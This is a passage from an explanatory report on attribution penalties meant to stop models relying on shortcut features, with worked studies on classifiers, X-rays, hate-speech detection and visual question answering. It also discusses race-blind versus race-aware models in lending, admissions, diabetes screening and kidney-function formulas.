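Conversely, an ordinary network that depends on the square can have a very faithful explanation, because the explanation highlights the square. Developers can use faithfulness to judge whether to believe an explanation, but an explanation they can believe may show that the model is bad.

### Marked words in text classifiers

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, looked for the same gap in text. They trained a transformer to tell positive from negative film reviews, using sentences in which the words that justify the label were marked. They added a penalty that grew with the mismatch between these marks and the attention weights in the network's top layer.

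They then checked whether attribution methods not used in training also pointed to the marked words. The scores below give the chance, in per cent, that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random ranking would get about 50. The last column is for networks that had to keep a different penalty, based on *attention rollout*, near its minimum. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers.

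| Attribution method | No penalty | Top-layer penalty | Strict all-layer penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-layer attention | 35.6 | 78.6 | 63.2 |
| Attention rollout | 27.9 | 27.9 | 89.1 |
| Gradient times input | 50.7 | 50.6 | 67.6 |
| ALTI | 59.0 | 64.5 | 87.9 |
| DecompX | 58.5 | 58.4 | 76.9 |

ALTI and DecompX trace how each word's information travels through the layers. With the top-layer penalty, the score for top-layer attention more than doubled, ALTI's rose slightly, and the other three barely changed. So there is little sign that the network relied more on the marked words. It seems to have kept using other words in the lower layers, where the penalty did not apply.

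Even so, this penalty helped a little on new kinds of review. The average classification score across four other collections rose from 90.1 to 91.0, mainly because fewer training runs went badly. The strict penalty did make every method highlight the marked words, but the score fell to 88.1. If heavier reliance on those words had caused the first improvement, increasing that reliance should not have removed the gain.

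Ferreira and colleagues studied one model and one task, and they inferred the model's reliance on words from several attributions without changing the words themselves. In a broader comparison, *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) penalised top-layer attention in four language models on 14 tasks. The accuracy results were similarly mixed, with average performance improving in 27 of the 56 combinations. The clearest improvement was in BERT, an early language model, whose score for spotting arguments on unfamiliar topics rose by 14%.

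### Five tests for a penalised model

A developer should compare the penalised model with one trained without the penalty, and preferably with a third trained on random markings. Ying and colleagues added the third model because earlier gains in question answering had persisted when other researchers replaced the human markings with random ones. In their main test, human markings raised accuracy on shifted data from 36.8% to 43.8%, while random ones lowered it to 33.3%, so the improvement came from what the human markings contained.

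The bank can measure reliance on postcode directly by changing each applicant's postcode, keeping everything else the same, and counting how many decisions change. This test doesn't detect reliance on proxies for postcode, because they stay fixed. Some of the altered applicants will also be unlike any real person. The result depends on the new postcodes too, since replacing a postcode with a similar one may not change any decisions.

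**Hide the feature.** The bank replaces postcode with a neutral value. For text or images, the developer can remove the disfavoured part, or keep only the approved part. The deletion and keep-only tests of explanations in the first section work the same way, and *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability* (2025) calls them *comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency*. Hiding has three blind spots:

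- The model may react to the gap. Deleting words leaves broken sentences that it never met in training.
- If two features carry the same information, hiding one may change nothing.
- The result depends on what surrounds the selected words. Kamp and colleagues give a review that the model judged more confidently positive from the marked words alone than from the whole sentence.

Kamp and colleagues also found that the model generally did well at classifying the sentences where removing the context lowered its confidence most. This is partly because confidence in the right answer can fall a long way only if it starts high.

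The developer can break the feature's correlation with the label by testing the model on data where the feature is random or points to the wrong answer. If such data would be hard to make, existing cases may be enough. *UNMASK* (2026) selects texts that contain a suspicious cue but have a label that contradicts it. It then checks whether the model predicts the cue's usual label more often than when the cue is absent.

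The bank could test its model only on past borrowers who repaid. Suppose the model would have refused 30% of those from postcodes with many defaults and 12% of those from elsewhere. The gap suggests that postcode counts against reliable people, though the two groups may also differ in income. This test covers only the correlation that the developer thought to break, and there may be no easy substitute for it. Ying and colleagues tried to predict accuracy on shifted data from sufficiency, invariance and uncertainty scores measured on ordinary data. Accuracy on ordinary data had a correlation of 0.86 with accuracy on shifted data, and adding the three scores did not improve the correlation.

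**Predicting the feature from the outputs.** The bank trains a second model to guess postcode or sex from the loan scores. If it succeeds, the scores still carry that information, perhaps through a proxy, but this doesn't show that the loan model uses the feature itself. The income-only model from the first section approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Guessing "man" for every approval and "woman" for every refusal is right 60% of the time, although sex is not an input. If the bank lowered the threshold for women until the approval rates matched, the same guesses would be right only half the time, even though the decisions would now depend on sex.

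**The test should use an attribution method that played no part in training and comes from a different family.** After a gradient penalty, for example, the bank could compute Shapley values. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, recommend correcting a model with several explanation methods at once. A developer who does this should reserve another method for the test. Even then, two methods can miss the same problem. Averaging heatmaps over a dataset can also mislead, because it relies on the shortcut appearing in the same place in every image, as *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) points out. Explanations can also be deliberately misleading, and Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that explanations computed after training can never certify that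 a model reasons fairly.

The bank should report each result on its own line. Here is an invented report for its gradient penalty on postcode:

| Measurement | No penalty | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Postcode's share of the gradients | 30% | 3% |
| Decisions that change when only postcode changes | 18% | 16% |
| Decisions that change when the bank hides postcode | 14% | 12% |
| Extra refusals of good payers in high-default postcodes | 18 points | 17 points |
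| Success at guessing the type of postcode from the score | 68% | 67% |
| Postcode's share of the Shapley values | 28% | 24% |

The separate lines show that the penalty nearly eliminated the one number it acted on and barely changed the others. Averaging the six relative changes would hide this, because the resulting fall of about 23% looks like partial success. If the second line had dropped to zero while the fifth had stayed at 67%, the bank would need to look for a proxy instead.

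### When attribution penalties do change the model

Dembinsky and colleagues accept that an attribution penalty can help when the markings follow the real cause of the right answer, and they cite a case from engineering.

In *Trustworthy AI-based crack-tip segmentation using domain-guided explanations*, Talies, Breitbarth and Melching (2025) trained networks to find the tip of a fatigue crack in a sheet of aluminium alloy from measurements of how the surface moves. An ordinary network mostly looked along the crack, where the measurements are often faulty. Fracture mechanics has a formula for the stress around the tip, so they used it to mark the region of high stress and trained networks to look there. For comparison, they trained other networks to look at corners of the image that should be uninformative. They trained ten networks of each version.

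On the test data least like the training data, networks guided to the high-stress region gave a usable answer, meaning exactly one connected patch, for 94% of images, compared with 86% without guidance. Their attributions also became more faithful, while those of networks guided to the corners became less faithful. A change in the heatmap's appearance alone would not explain both results. However, the test images had no labels, so nobody checked whether the patch was in the right place.

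In a second version, the researchers shaded the same region by the amount of stress instead of giving it a sharp edge. Although this marking was based on good physics, the networks trained with it gave a usable answer for only 67% of the images, fewer than the networks steered to the corners, and results varied widely between training runs.

Tests on ordinary photographs also provide favourable evidence. In *Concept-Guided Fine-Tuning*, Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026) had a language model list the distinctive parts of each kind of object, such as a bird's wings and long beak, and a second model find them in the images. They then trained existing networks to put their attributions on those parts, using only 1,500 photographs. Accuracy rose by 7 to 8 points on ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that ordinary networks get wrong, and by about 6 points on ObjectNet, which shows objects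 in unusual positions and settings. It rose about as much for kinds of object that were not in the 1,500 photographs.

The full method raised one network's ImageNet-A accuracy from 16.1% to 24.1%, but without the penalty on the background, accuracy reached only 19.1%. Outlining whole objects instead of their parts worked slightly less well. Elisha and colleagues also tested a method that alters the training images. On rotated objects, it raised the same network's accuracy from 40.3% to 50.7%, most of the gain from their own method, which reached 52.2%. These are gains in accuracy on unfamiliar images, so they don't directly measure how much the networks still rely on backgrounds.

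Ying and colleagues offer a reason why the results differ so much. They sorted four million predictions by how faithful and how plausible the explanation was. Among the most faithful explanations, predictions were right about 90% of the time when the explanation closely matched the human marking, and about 12.5% of the time when it hardly matched at all. Among unfaithful explanations, accuracy barely varied with plausibility. This doesn't prove that plausible explanations cause better predictions, but it fits the idea that a penalty helps when it acts on a faithful attribution.

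In their data, Alignment alone raised accuracy under shift from 36.8% to 41.6%, slightly more than Sufficiency did. Those markings were exact because they came from the program that drew the scenes. But the clothing outlines were just as precise, and Alignment did little for the clothing networks, so accurate markings are not enough by themselves.

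## When the human markings are incomplete or wrong

A model can follow its markings exactly and still do badly if the people who made them were mistaken. The table lists four common mistakes, with examples from the imaginary bank. A developer can look for signs of these mistakes by comparing the penalised model with an unpenalised one, both on ordinary test data and on data from changed conditions.

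| Mistake | Example | Typical sign |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidding a useful feature | The bank penalises time in the current job, which does predict repayment. | Accuracy falls on both kinds of data. |
| Permitting a harmful feature | Nobody marks the form number as a shortcut. | Accuracy stays high on ordinary data and low on changed data. |
| Marking too coarsely | The bank penalises a whole transaction history because of one misleading entry. | Accuracy rises for some kinds of case and falls for others. |
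| Keeping a marking after conditions change | The bank rewards long service with one employer, and then the town's main factory closes. | Results on old test data stay good while results on recent cases get worse. |

Correctly penalising a shortcut usually lowers accuracy slightly on ordinary data and raises it somewhat on data where the shortcut no longer holds. These changes are only clues to whether the marking is right, because a penalty that is far too strong lowers accuracy on both kinds of data even when the marking is correct.

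### Expert masks on chest X-rays

Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, trained networks on two medical tasks, including recognising an enlarged heart in X-rays from two imaging centres. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one centre, and in testing, 90% came from the other, so a network that learned to recognise the centre would fail. The mask was a circle that left out the edges of the image, where the centres' images differed.

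The other task was to recognise pneumonia. Here the planted shortcut was the direction of the X-ray beam through the chest, and the masks were boxes around the signs of disease. The researchers also ran both tasks without a planted shortcut.

They compared five ways of using the masks:

- Shuffled surroundings: train only on images whose pixels outside the mask are in random order.
- ActDiff: show the network both versions of each image and penalise differences between its internal activations.
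- Adversarial: train a second network to tell the two versions apart, and reward the first for fooling it.
- GradMask: penalise the gradient of the difference between the two classes' scores outside the mask.
- Gradient penalty: use Ross and colleagues' original method.

The table shows the average AUC over ten training runs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last column shows, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much the network's gradients overlapped with the pneumonia boxes when the shortcut was reversed.

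| Method | Heart, shortcut reversed | Heart, no shortcut | Pneumonia, shortcut reversed | Pneumonia, no shortcut | Overlap with boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No masks | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled surroundings | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
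| Gradient penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 | 0.11 |

When the data contained no shortcut, the circle masks did little harm, except with ActDiff, whose results varied so much between runs that training probably failed in some of them. The boxes did more harm. Shuffling everything outside them reduced the AUC for pneumonia from 0.76 to 0.50. Part of that fall may come from testing on unshuffled images, which these networks had never seen. But the ActDiff networks had seen unshuffled images, and their AUC still fell to 0.60. The boxes probably left out useful evidence elsewhere in the chest.

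When the shortcut was reversed, the same boxes helped ActDiff raise the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68, though no method got back to 0.76. Viviano and colleagues point out that a shortcut can also lie inside a mask. The direction of the beam affects the whole image, so the boxes probably included some of the harmful feature and excluded some of the useful evidence.

Heatmaps would not have reliably revealed either mistake. ActDiff had the best AUC on the reversed pneumonia images, but its gradients overlapped less with the boxes than the ordinary network's did. GradMask's gradients overlapped the most, but it did no better than guessing. However, overlap and accuracy rose together on artificial images where the shortcut was in a separate corner. The X-ray datasets were small and the shifts extreme, so overlap and accuracy may be more strongly linked in other medical data.

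Markings on text can be too coarse as well. *Hybrid Attribution Priors* reports that common attribution methods mark "set" and "alarm" when a user asks a voice assistant to set an alarm. Requests to check an alarm also contain "alarm", so a model that learns from these markings may confuse the two kinds of request more often.

Markings can also become outdated. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) tested 20 language models on hate speech as its vocabulary changed, and found that fixed and time-sensitive tests gave different results. A fixed list of marked words has the same problem, because it misses new insults and may keep penalising reliance on a word whose use has changed.

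### Identity words in toxic-comment classifiers

Websites use classifiers to find abusive comments. Words such as "gay", "Muslim" and "black" often appear in the abusive comments in the training data, so a classifier can learn to treat the words themselves as abusive. Liu and Avci (2019), in *Incorporating Priors with Feature Attribution on Text Classification*, trained a network on 95,692 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The network gave "I am gay" a 91.5% probability of being toxic and "I am straight" 8.5%.

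They then penalised the squared integrated gradients of a list of identity words. The two probabilities became 14.1% and 14.4%. The F1 score, which combines the share of toxic comments found with the share of flagged comments that are toxic, rose from 0.728 to 0.752. Replacing every identity word with the same placeholder also treated the groups alike, but lowered the F1 score to 0.607.

Liu and Avci tested fairness by putting different identity words into made-up sentences such as "Being ___ is wonderful" and "You are a moronic ___". The right label never depends on the identity word, so a classifier that ignores identity words completely is ideal for this test, and the test can't detect mistakes caused by ignoring them. Liu and Avci acknowledge that their classifier also ignores an identity word when the word is itself the insult.

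In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation* (2020), Kennedy, Jin and colleagues measured some of that harm. They trained BERT on posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech, and tested it on other Gab posts and on New York Times articles that mentioned the same 25 groups. They assumed that none of the articles was hateful. The figures are percentages, averaged over ten runs.

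| Training | Hateful Gab posts found | Flagged Gab posts that were hateful | Articles wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66.8 | 69.9 | 22.2 |
| Identity words removed | 60.1 | 67.6 | 10.2 |
| Weak penalty (λ = 0.1) | 69.0 | 70.2 | 16.8 |
| Strong penalty (λ = 1) | 69.4 | 64.3 | 9.9 |

Removing the words more than halved the false alarms on news articles, but the classifier missed about 25 more of the 372 hateful posts. The strong penalty reduced those false alarms just as much without missing more hateful posts, but it wrongly flagged roughly 35 more Gab posts than ordinary training did. The weak penalty improved all three figures, but it reduced false alarms on news articles less than the other two methods did. The share of hateful posts found varied by several points between runs, so the small differences in that column mean little.

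This penalty still lets the model rely on a word that matters only in a hateful context. A word's importance is the average change in the score when the word is masked in many versions of the sentence, whose neighbouring words a language model has replaced. Suppose that masking a group's name lowers the hate score by 3 in the original sentence and in one of 20 rewritten versions, and has no effect in the other 19. The average is 0.15, and the penalty before multiplying by λ is the square of that, about 0.02, compared with 9 if it were based on the original sentence alone.

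A blanket penalty on group names fails when the name makes the sentence an attack. Muscato, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreeing Rationales*, discuss a post that says girls joining the Boy Scouts can bring the boys sandwiches "like real women". The same post about "new members" and "real campers" would insult nobody. A classifier that cannot use "girls" or "women" is unlikely to tell the two versions apart.

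Rewarding a model for relying on the words people mark carries its own risk. In HateXplain, a collection of about 20,000 social media posts, annotators marked the words that justified each label, often including the group's name along with the insult. In *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025) trained BERT to attend to the marked words. The resulting model scored 0.84 at separating toxic posts that mention a group from normal posts that don't, compared with 0.76 for ordinary BERT. But when all the posts mentioned a group, it scored 0.71 at separating toxic posts from normal ones, compared with 0.76 for ordinary BERT.

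### Random markings that helped as much as human ones

In visual question answering, a model receives a photograph and a question about it, but models often answer from the question alone. If most bananas in the training data are yellow, for example, a model can answer "yellow" without using the photograph. The VQA-CPv2 dataset reveals this reliance on the question by changing how common each answer is between training and test.

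HINT and SCR train a model to be more sensitive to the image regions that people consider relevant, and both had raised test accuracy by 8 to 10 points. In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) tested whether the human guidance caused these gains. They reversed the importance scores, so that the model had to focus on regions people considered irrelevant, and also tried random scores, either fixed or redrawn on every pass through the data. Each cell gives the percentage accuracy for HINT and then SCR. The last column is for VQAv2, a dataset in which each answer is as common in training as in test.

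| Guidance | VQA-CPv2, training | VQA-CPv2, test | VQAv2, validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| Human | 73.9 / 75.9 | 48.2 / 49.1 | 61.3 / 61.3 |
| Reversed | 71.2 / 75.7 | 48.0 / 49.2 | 60.3 / 59.1 |
| Random, fixed | 72.0 / 70.0 | 48.1 / 49.1 | 59.5 / 61.4 |
| Random, redrawn | 71.9 / 69.6 | 48.1 / 49.2 | 59.4 / 61.5 |

On the shifted test, human guidance was no better than reversed or random guidance. The different versions also succeeded or failed on the same questions about 90% of the time.

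Shrestha and colleagues argue that all these penalties help by disturbing the model's fit to the training data. The model then relies less on how common each answer was in training, which improves accuracy when those frequencies differ in the test data. Where the frequencies stayed the same, accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points.

They tested this explanation with a penalty that involves no image regions. It adds a second error term, calculated as if every possible answer were wrong. If the data give an answer a score of $t$ and the model gives it $p$, the total is

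$$-\left[t\log p + (1-t)\log(1-p)\right] - \log(1-p)$$

which is smallest at $p = t/2$. The term pushes the model to be half as confident, without any information about where to look. Applying it to a fixed 1% of the data raised test accuracy to 48.9%, about as much as HINT and SCR did.

A penalty can help by making it harder for the model to memorise patterns in the training data, regardless of which features people marked. So better accuracy on shifted data does not prove that the markings were right, and wrong markings can go unnoticed because they seem to help.

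The human guidance did have some effect on where the models looked. A larger share of correct answers relied on relevant regions with human guidance than with the other kinds, but that share was still only 30% for HINT and 20% for SCR. Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, defend the general approach. They argue that the image data given to these models often lacks the object that people marked, and they found that such methods can work much better when the evaluation corrects for this.

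### Noisy markings from people and language models

Random markings are not always harmless. In Ying and colleagues' experiment they lowered accuracy, while human ones raised it. Muscato and colleagues found a mixed picture when they trained Eilertsen and colleagues' type of model on different versions of the annotators' markings:

| Words marked | English accuracy | Portuguese accuracy |
|---|---|---|
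| By at least half the annotators | 69.6% | 90.4% |
| By any annotator | 67.4% | 89.7% |
| At random | 65.9% | 90.4% |

Each version was trained only once, but the 3.7-point gap in English accuracy between majority and random markings is probably real, because accuracy varied by only about 0.7 points between Eilertsen and colleagues' runs with majority markings. Good markings gave only a small improvement over ordinary BERT, which reached 69.0%. In the Portuguese data, what people had marked made no difference to accuracy.

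Annotators disagree about which words matter. In the English data, the words that different annotators marked overlapped by only 35%. Kamp and colleagues found that including every word marked by any annotator mostly worked better than keeping only the words that all of them marked. Muscato and colleagues got better results with the words marked by a majority than with every marked word, so the best choice may lie between the two extremes.

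They also tried graded markings, in which a word counts for more if more annotators chose it. Accuracy did not clearly improve, but the model's probabilities came closer to the split of opinion among annotators. They also replaced the majority labels with graded ones, so the markings may not have caused the closer match.

Markings written by language models also have faults. *LIME-LLM* (2026) had a language model mark words in film reviews and ungrammatical sentences, guided by 30 human examples for each task, and kept only the cases where the language model also gave the right label. This filter removes reasons for wrong answers, but a right answer can still come with poor reasons. *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?* (2026) examined explanations language models wrote for judging whether claims were true. Many contained useless steps or too few useful ones, even when the verdict was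 correct.

*X-MuTeST* (2026) first trains a hate-speech classifier on human markings and then replaces them with the words that its own explanation method ranks highest. Any mistake in those explanations becomes part of the training target.

### Real signal or shortcut

A feature that looks wrong to people can be real evidence. Doctors often X-ray patients who are too ill to stand from front to back. The direction of the beam has nothing to do with the lungs, but it helps indicate how ill a patient is. It is therefore useful for predicting who will need intensive care, as long as doctors keep choosing the direction in the same way, but it is a shortcut for a model meant to recognise pneumonia from the lungs.

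A developer may not be able to tell from training data alone whether such a correlation will last. Suppose that in each of two hospitals, 60 of 100 patients X-rayed lying down have pneumonia, compared with 20 of 100 X-rayed standing. In hospital A, the illness makes patients too weak to stand. In hospital B, a researcher happened to collect most of the pneumonia cases from a ward that uses a portable machine to X-ray patients in bed. If the data are otherwise the same, a training method will learn the same rule from both. But when the hospitals collect new images from all their wards, the correlation will persist in A and disappear in B. To predict this, the developer needs to know how the data came about, or needs data from another place or time.

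Wang and colleagues suggest asking whether the right label would change if something else replaced the feature. Replacing "Spielberg" with "Kevin" leaves a film review positive, but replacing "interesting" with "boring" changes the label. This works because a person can read the new sentence and label it. Nobody can judge this way whether a loan applicant with a different postcode would have repaid. The answer for an identity word also depends on the sentence, so a single list of words can't capture it.

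### Safeguards against faulty markings

Unlike a strict penalty, a soft one lets the model keep using a wrongly marked feature if the feature improves its predictions enough. When Ferreira and colleagues forced a model's gradient-based attributions to match the human markings closely, the model's score on one collection of film reviews fell from 91.0 to 75.8, with large differences between runs. A developer should start with a small λ and raise it only while accuracy on changed data improves.

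Annotators should be able to answer "don't know" about a feature, and the penalty should then skip that feature. Eilertsen and colleagues switch off their penalty for posts without markings. Wang and colleagues set a separate penalty strength for unmarked words. If two of three annotators object to a feature, the developer can multiply its penalty by two thirds instead of treating the vote as unanimous.

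The control model with random markings from the previous section is a fair comparison only if those markings cover as many words or pixels as the human ones. The developer should also repeat the training with several random sets and tune λ with equal care for human and random markings. HINT with human guidance gained 8.1 points over no guidance, but only 0.1 over fixed random guidance. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) also proposes testing with incomplete markings, such as only the top half of the relevant region. Shrestha and colleagues recommend reporting training accuracy too, because a model that has learned to use the right evidence should not get much worse on its training data.

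The developer also needs test data from conditions that differ from those in training, such as a later year, another hospital or a different website. The data should include cases where the penalised feature is harmless and cases where it determines the correct answer. The New York Times articles contain only harmless mentions, so a classifier that never flagged anything would score 100% on them. A hate-speech test also needs attacks like the Boy Scouts post.

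The bank needs to renew these test data regularly. At each review, it could train an unpenalised model on recent applications, retrain the penalised one on the same data, and compare them on applications that arrived later. If the unpenalised model is now clearly more accurate, a feature that was once a shortcut may have become useful, and the people who marked it should reconsider it.

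## Down-weighting sensitive attributes and what happens to the people concerned

People who want a model to ignore race or sex usually hope to protect a group from harm. Whether this works depends on why the groups differ in the data. A *blind model* trains without the sensitive attribute, and an *aware model* trains with it. If the same test score or symptom means different things in different groups, a blind model still has to apply one rule to everyone, and that rule will be wrong for each group.

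### How one shared rule goes wrong

Suppose 100 people with identical incomes, postcodes and engineered scores apply to the imaginary bank. Twenty are women, of whom 90% would repay, and 80 are men, of whom 80% would. The best a blind model can do is give everyone the average, 82%. For any set of features $x$, its estimate is

$$r_{\text{blind}}(x) = s\,r_A(x) + (1-s)\,r_B(x)$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the true rates in groups A and B, and $s$ is A's share of the people with those features. Subtracting $r_A$ from the blind model's prediction gives an error of $(1-s)(r_B - r_A)$ for group A, so the smaller group gets the larger error. The model underestimates the women's repayment rate by 8 percentage points and overestimates the men's by 2. If the bank lends only to people with at least an 85% chance of repaying, it refuses all 20 women, although their repayment rate as a group meets that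 threshold.

An aware model can correct a constant difference like this by adding one number for sex. That isn't enough when a feature is informative in one group and useless in another. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues imagine a firm whose managers rate salesmen honestly but give every saleswoman the lowest rating. The ratings help to predict men's future sales but not women's. A blind model treats a low rating the same way for everyone, so it underestimates the women. To avoid this, a model needs to know each person's sex and include an *interaction*, a term that gives ratings a different weight for women than for men.

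### College admissions

Kleinberg and colleagues looked for this problem in a US government survey that followed children from eighth grade in 1988 into their twenties. Their sample had 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. They trained models to predict who would have a college grade average below 2.75, and then simulated admissions. One model was blind to race, one was aware of it, and another used data adjusted so that Black and white students had the same average on every high-school measure.

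For each model, the researchers varied how many Black students the college admitted and recorded what share of the whole class would earn low grades. With that share held at 14%, the results were:

| Model | Black students as a share of those admitted |
|---|---|
| Blind | 7% |
| Preprocessed data | 11% |
| Aware | 19% |

The blind model did worst because high-school results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students. It put some Black students in the second-riskiest tenth of applicants when they belonged in the safest tenth. A college using it would reject some Black applicants who would do well and admit others who would do worse. Equalising the averages does not change how strongly each test predicts grades within a group, which is probably why preprocessing achieved only part of the gain.

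These figures come from simulations in which the college ranked Black and white applicants in separate lists and chose how far down each list to go, even when the model that produced the ranking did not use race. They therefore show how much a more accurate ranking helps a college that already wants more Black students, not what happens at a college that ignores race. The sample included only 469 Black students, so the exact shares are uncertain. A US college could hardly use this procedure today, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

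### Screening for diabetes

A similar error occurs in medicine, where it can lead people to miss a useful test. In *Designing Equitable Algorithms*, Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues (2023) estimated diabetes risk from a national health survey of 18,000 US adults. Earlier research suggested that patients benefit from screening if their risk is above 1.5%, and that below that level the cost and inconvenience outweigh the expected gain.

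A blind model that used age and body mass index (BMI) underestimated the risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. The researchers give two hypothetical cases:

| Patient | Blind estimate | Actual rate among such patients | Blind model's advice | Better advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian, aged 30, BMI 21.5 | 1.15% | Close to 2% | Do not screen | Screen |
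| White, aged 40, BMI 20.5 | 1.9% | 1.3% | Screen | Do not screen |

Under the blind model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would miss a screening they could expect to benefit from, and about 9% of White patients would be screened when they could expect to be worse off for it. The aware model avoided these systematic errors.

Most of the Asian patients who miss out on screening do not have diabetes, and many probably have a risk close to the 1.5% threshold, where a wrong decision does little harm. If the benefit of screening is proportional to how far a patient's risk exceeds the threshold, a patient with a 2% risk loses a seventeenth as much by missing it as a patient with a 10% risk. The percentages therefore measure how many people get the wrong advice, but not how much it harms them.

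Forcing equal screening rates would not solve the problem. With the race-aware model and a single threshold for everyone, 93% of Asian patients and 76% of White patients qualified. To screen 85% of each group, doctors would have to raise the threshold to about 2.5% for Asian patients and lower it to about 1% for White patients. More Asian patients would then miss a useful test, and more White patients would get an unnecessary one.

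### Four public programmes

Blindness harms minorities less consistently in practice than those two studies suggest. Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, removed a protected attribute from models for four programmes, each with too little money to help everyone. They measured fairness by comparing *recall*, the share of the people or cases in need that the model selected, between groups.

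| Programme | Attribute removed | Effect on fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach to people at risk of jail, Kansas | Race | Somewhat worse on average |
| Housing safety inspections, San Jose | Median income | None |
| Support for pupils at risk of dropping out, El Salvador | Age relative to school grade | Somewhat better |
| Help for school projects seeking donations, US | Poverty level | Somewhat better |

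The original models had gaps in recall of 30% to 100%, and removing the attribute never closed one completely. In El Salvador, the improvement also came with a moderate loss of accuracy. The housing model had 1,657 features, including house prices and census data, which could probably stand in for an area's income when income itself was left out. Only one of the four attributes was race, so the study can't show what removing race usually does.

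Setting a separate cut-off for each group removed the gaps in all four programmes with no noticeable loss of accuracy. But that method uses the sensitive attribute to make the decision, which is illegal in some fields, such as lending.

### Race in the formula for kidney function

Medicine has tested removing race as an input on a large scale. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear from the blood. The resulting figure, the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR), falls as the kidneys fail. Researchers had found higher creatinine on average in people of African ancestry, so they built a correction for race into the formulas. The 2009 version of one widely used formula, CKD-EPI, raised the estimate by about 16% for Black patients.

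The correction could delay a transplant for Black patients. *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains that US patients begin to collect waiting time for a kidney once their eGFR falls below 20. If a blood test gives an uncorrected estimate of 18, a white patient qualifies, but the correction raises a Black patient's estimate to 20.9, so their disease has to get worse before they can begin to collect waiting time.

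Critics also objected to treating race, a social category, as a fact about the body. In 2020, two US kidney organisations set up a task force, which recommended a formula without race. In 2022, the US transplant network made race-neutral estimates compulsory for new registrations. Transplant centres also had to restore waiting time that Black candidates had lost.

Removing race from clinical formulas had measurable benefits. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports on 274 Black patients who were eligible for extra waiting time at one centre. Of these, 109 received it, gaining 2.7 years on average. Another 104 got nothing because the centre lacked the necessary laboratory records, and nine had died. In the Philadelphia area, where 12 health systems dropped race from four formulas, 721 patients moved onto or up the transplant list, according to AONL's *Health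 systems remove race from clinical algorithms*. Delco Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) reports that 63 of them received a kidney during 2023. Some might have received one anyway. Because donated kidneys are limited, other patients must have waited longer, which is fair if the old formula had wrongly put them ahead.

Researchers fitted the new 2021 formula to Black and other patients together, so it behaves like the shared rule in the bank example. It tends to estimate Black patients' kidney function slightly too low and other patients' slightly too high. An estimate that is too low can get a patient onto the transplant list earlier, but it could also lead to too small a drug dose, because doctors use eGFR to set doses. *Urological impact of race-free estimated glomerular filtration rate equations* notes that the European federation of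 laboratory medicine opposed the change.

Clinical practice in the US is still moving away from using race. In June 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) and a coalition of pharmacy organisations called for race-free estimates to be used in medication decisions too. In October, McGovern (2026) reported in *From Equation to Equity* that health systems had adopted the new formula unevenly. KFF, a US health policy organisation, reports in its review *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) that a growing number of medical specialties and institutions have dropped race-based tools.

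Better measurement could resolve part of the dispute. Creatinine comes from muscle, so its level varies for reasons unrelated to the kidneys. The level of cystatin C, another substance in the blood, depends less on muscle. *Evaluation of race-free eGFR equations in individuals of different ethnicity* describes formulas that use cystatin C, alone or with creatinine, and need no race term.

Doctors have made a similar change for lung function. In 2023, the main European and American societies for lung medicine endorsed formulas that average across racial groups. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* cites evidence that these improve the diagnosis of lung disease in Black people and may improve their access to transplants. But whether a correction helps a patient can depend on which decision the doctor is making. A lower lung score could count against a Black patient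 who needs an operation, because surgeons are wary of operating on people with weak lungs.

### Disease predictions that got worse without race

The old kidney formula's adjustment for race made Black patients look healthier than they were, but in several models that predict future disease, removing race has that effect.

*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* examined a model that doctors use to decide how often to screen women. With race and ethnicity included, the model predicted the right number of advanced cancers among both Black and Asian women. Without them, it predicted 39% too few among Black women and 28% too many among Asian women. Among Black women who developed advanced cancer, removing race and ethnicity lowered the share classed as at intermediate or high risk from 75.3% to 47.5%. Among Asian women who developed it, the share rose from 6.1%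 to 16.7% because the model overstated their risk.

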